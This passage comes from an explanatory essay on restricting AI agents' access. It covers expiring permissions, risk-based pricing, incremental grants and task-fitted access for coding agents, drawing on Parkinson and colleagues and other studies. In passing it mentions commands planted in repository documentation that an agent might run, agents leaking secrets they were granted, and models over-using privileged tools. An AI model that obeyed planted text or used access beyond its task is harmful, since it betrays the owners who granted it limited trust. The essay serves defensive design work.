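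Each extra permission expires after a set time, and more powerful ones expire sooner. In the example settings, the agent can hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. It can also give up a permission early to save points, and it loses all extra permissions if the budget runs out. This addresses the leftover access that CreepScope measures, without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. The necessary parts already exist to some extent. Parkinson and colleagues note that applications connected to GitHub can obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

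Under risk-based pricing, an agent sees how many points each option would use and how many its unused permissions are using, so it can look for a way to do the task with fewer. People have proposed pricing access by risk since at least 2004, originally for the US intelligence community, but such schemes gave employees one more thing to decide. A model can compare prices at every step without fatigue. An earlier study gives some reason to expect models to respond to prices, since labeling tools with their privilege levels reduced models' use of over-privileged tools by up to half. But models have no built-in motivation to save points, and they might ignore the prices or abandon useful work to keep them low. The prices could also help an attacker, because a file with an unusually high price is probably sensitive.

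The ban would disrupt ordinary work. An email inbox contains private messages and text from strangers, so an assistant that had read it couldn't send a reply without an exception. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with moving private code to a public repository. They suggest that the owner approve each exception, or that a trusted process clean the material and pass it to a separate session. If exceptions became routine, people would probably approve them as carelessly as they approve other prompts.

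Finally, the price applies only to access that passes through the software that issues permissions. The scheme doesn't charge for a forgotten token on the disk or make it expire. Anyone using elastic access would first have to find and remove the agent's other credentials, which is much of the work of removing ambient authority.

### Starting small

An agent can start a task without a complete list of the access it will need. Critics of fitted access are right that nobody can specify all general-purpose work beforehand. An agent investigating a crash, for example, may discover only after an hour that the fault lies in another repository. It can start with read access to one project and request access to the second repository when it finds evidence that the fault is there.

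Xu found that in 23,448 workflows on Google's services, choosing a smallest grant for each step led to a smallest grant for the whole workflow about 99% of the time. This suggests that an agent that can't foresee its later steps need not end up with much more access than one that can, at least if it chooses a smallest grant at each step.

*AC4A* (2026) describes how such requests could work. A user can write, for example, that an agent may see their calendar for July, and a model turns this into a formal permission that the user can edit. If the software later denies an action, it shows which access is missing, so the user can add only that. Overlapping permissions remain a problem because removing one doesn't end access that another still covers.

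If an agent's access grows by request, a person or program must still judge each request. If the user decides, the agent may ask too often, and many people put off the decision by choosing "ask" over a firm rule. If software approves everything within limits the owner has set, those limits determine how much access the agent can get. In the example from Parkinson and colleagues, the limits let the agent request read and write access to all 50 repositories. A general assistant would need even wider limits, so the critics' objection applies to these limits too, although the agent would hold only a small part of that access at any moment.

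Fitted access therefore looks most practical for work that repeats. A weekly summary of bug reports needs the same two permissions each time, and a developer can test whether they are enough. Parkinson and colleagues also propose that software review past tasks and suggest changes to the agent's baseline permissions, adding those the agent keeps requesting and removing those it never uses. The owner would decide, because frequent use doesn't prove that permanent access is safe.

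Developers already use agents heavily for coding, where access is harder to fit to a task in advance. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the release pipeline. But it notes that nobody has tested how well designs that separate trusted from untrusted text work in software repositories. Documentation in repositories often contains commands that an agent should run, which makes planted commands harder to recognize.

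Small, temporary grants also can't make every mistake harmless. An agent can publish a secret seconds after receiving permission, long before it expires. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore either forbid irreversible actions or require separate approval for each one.
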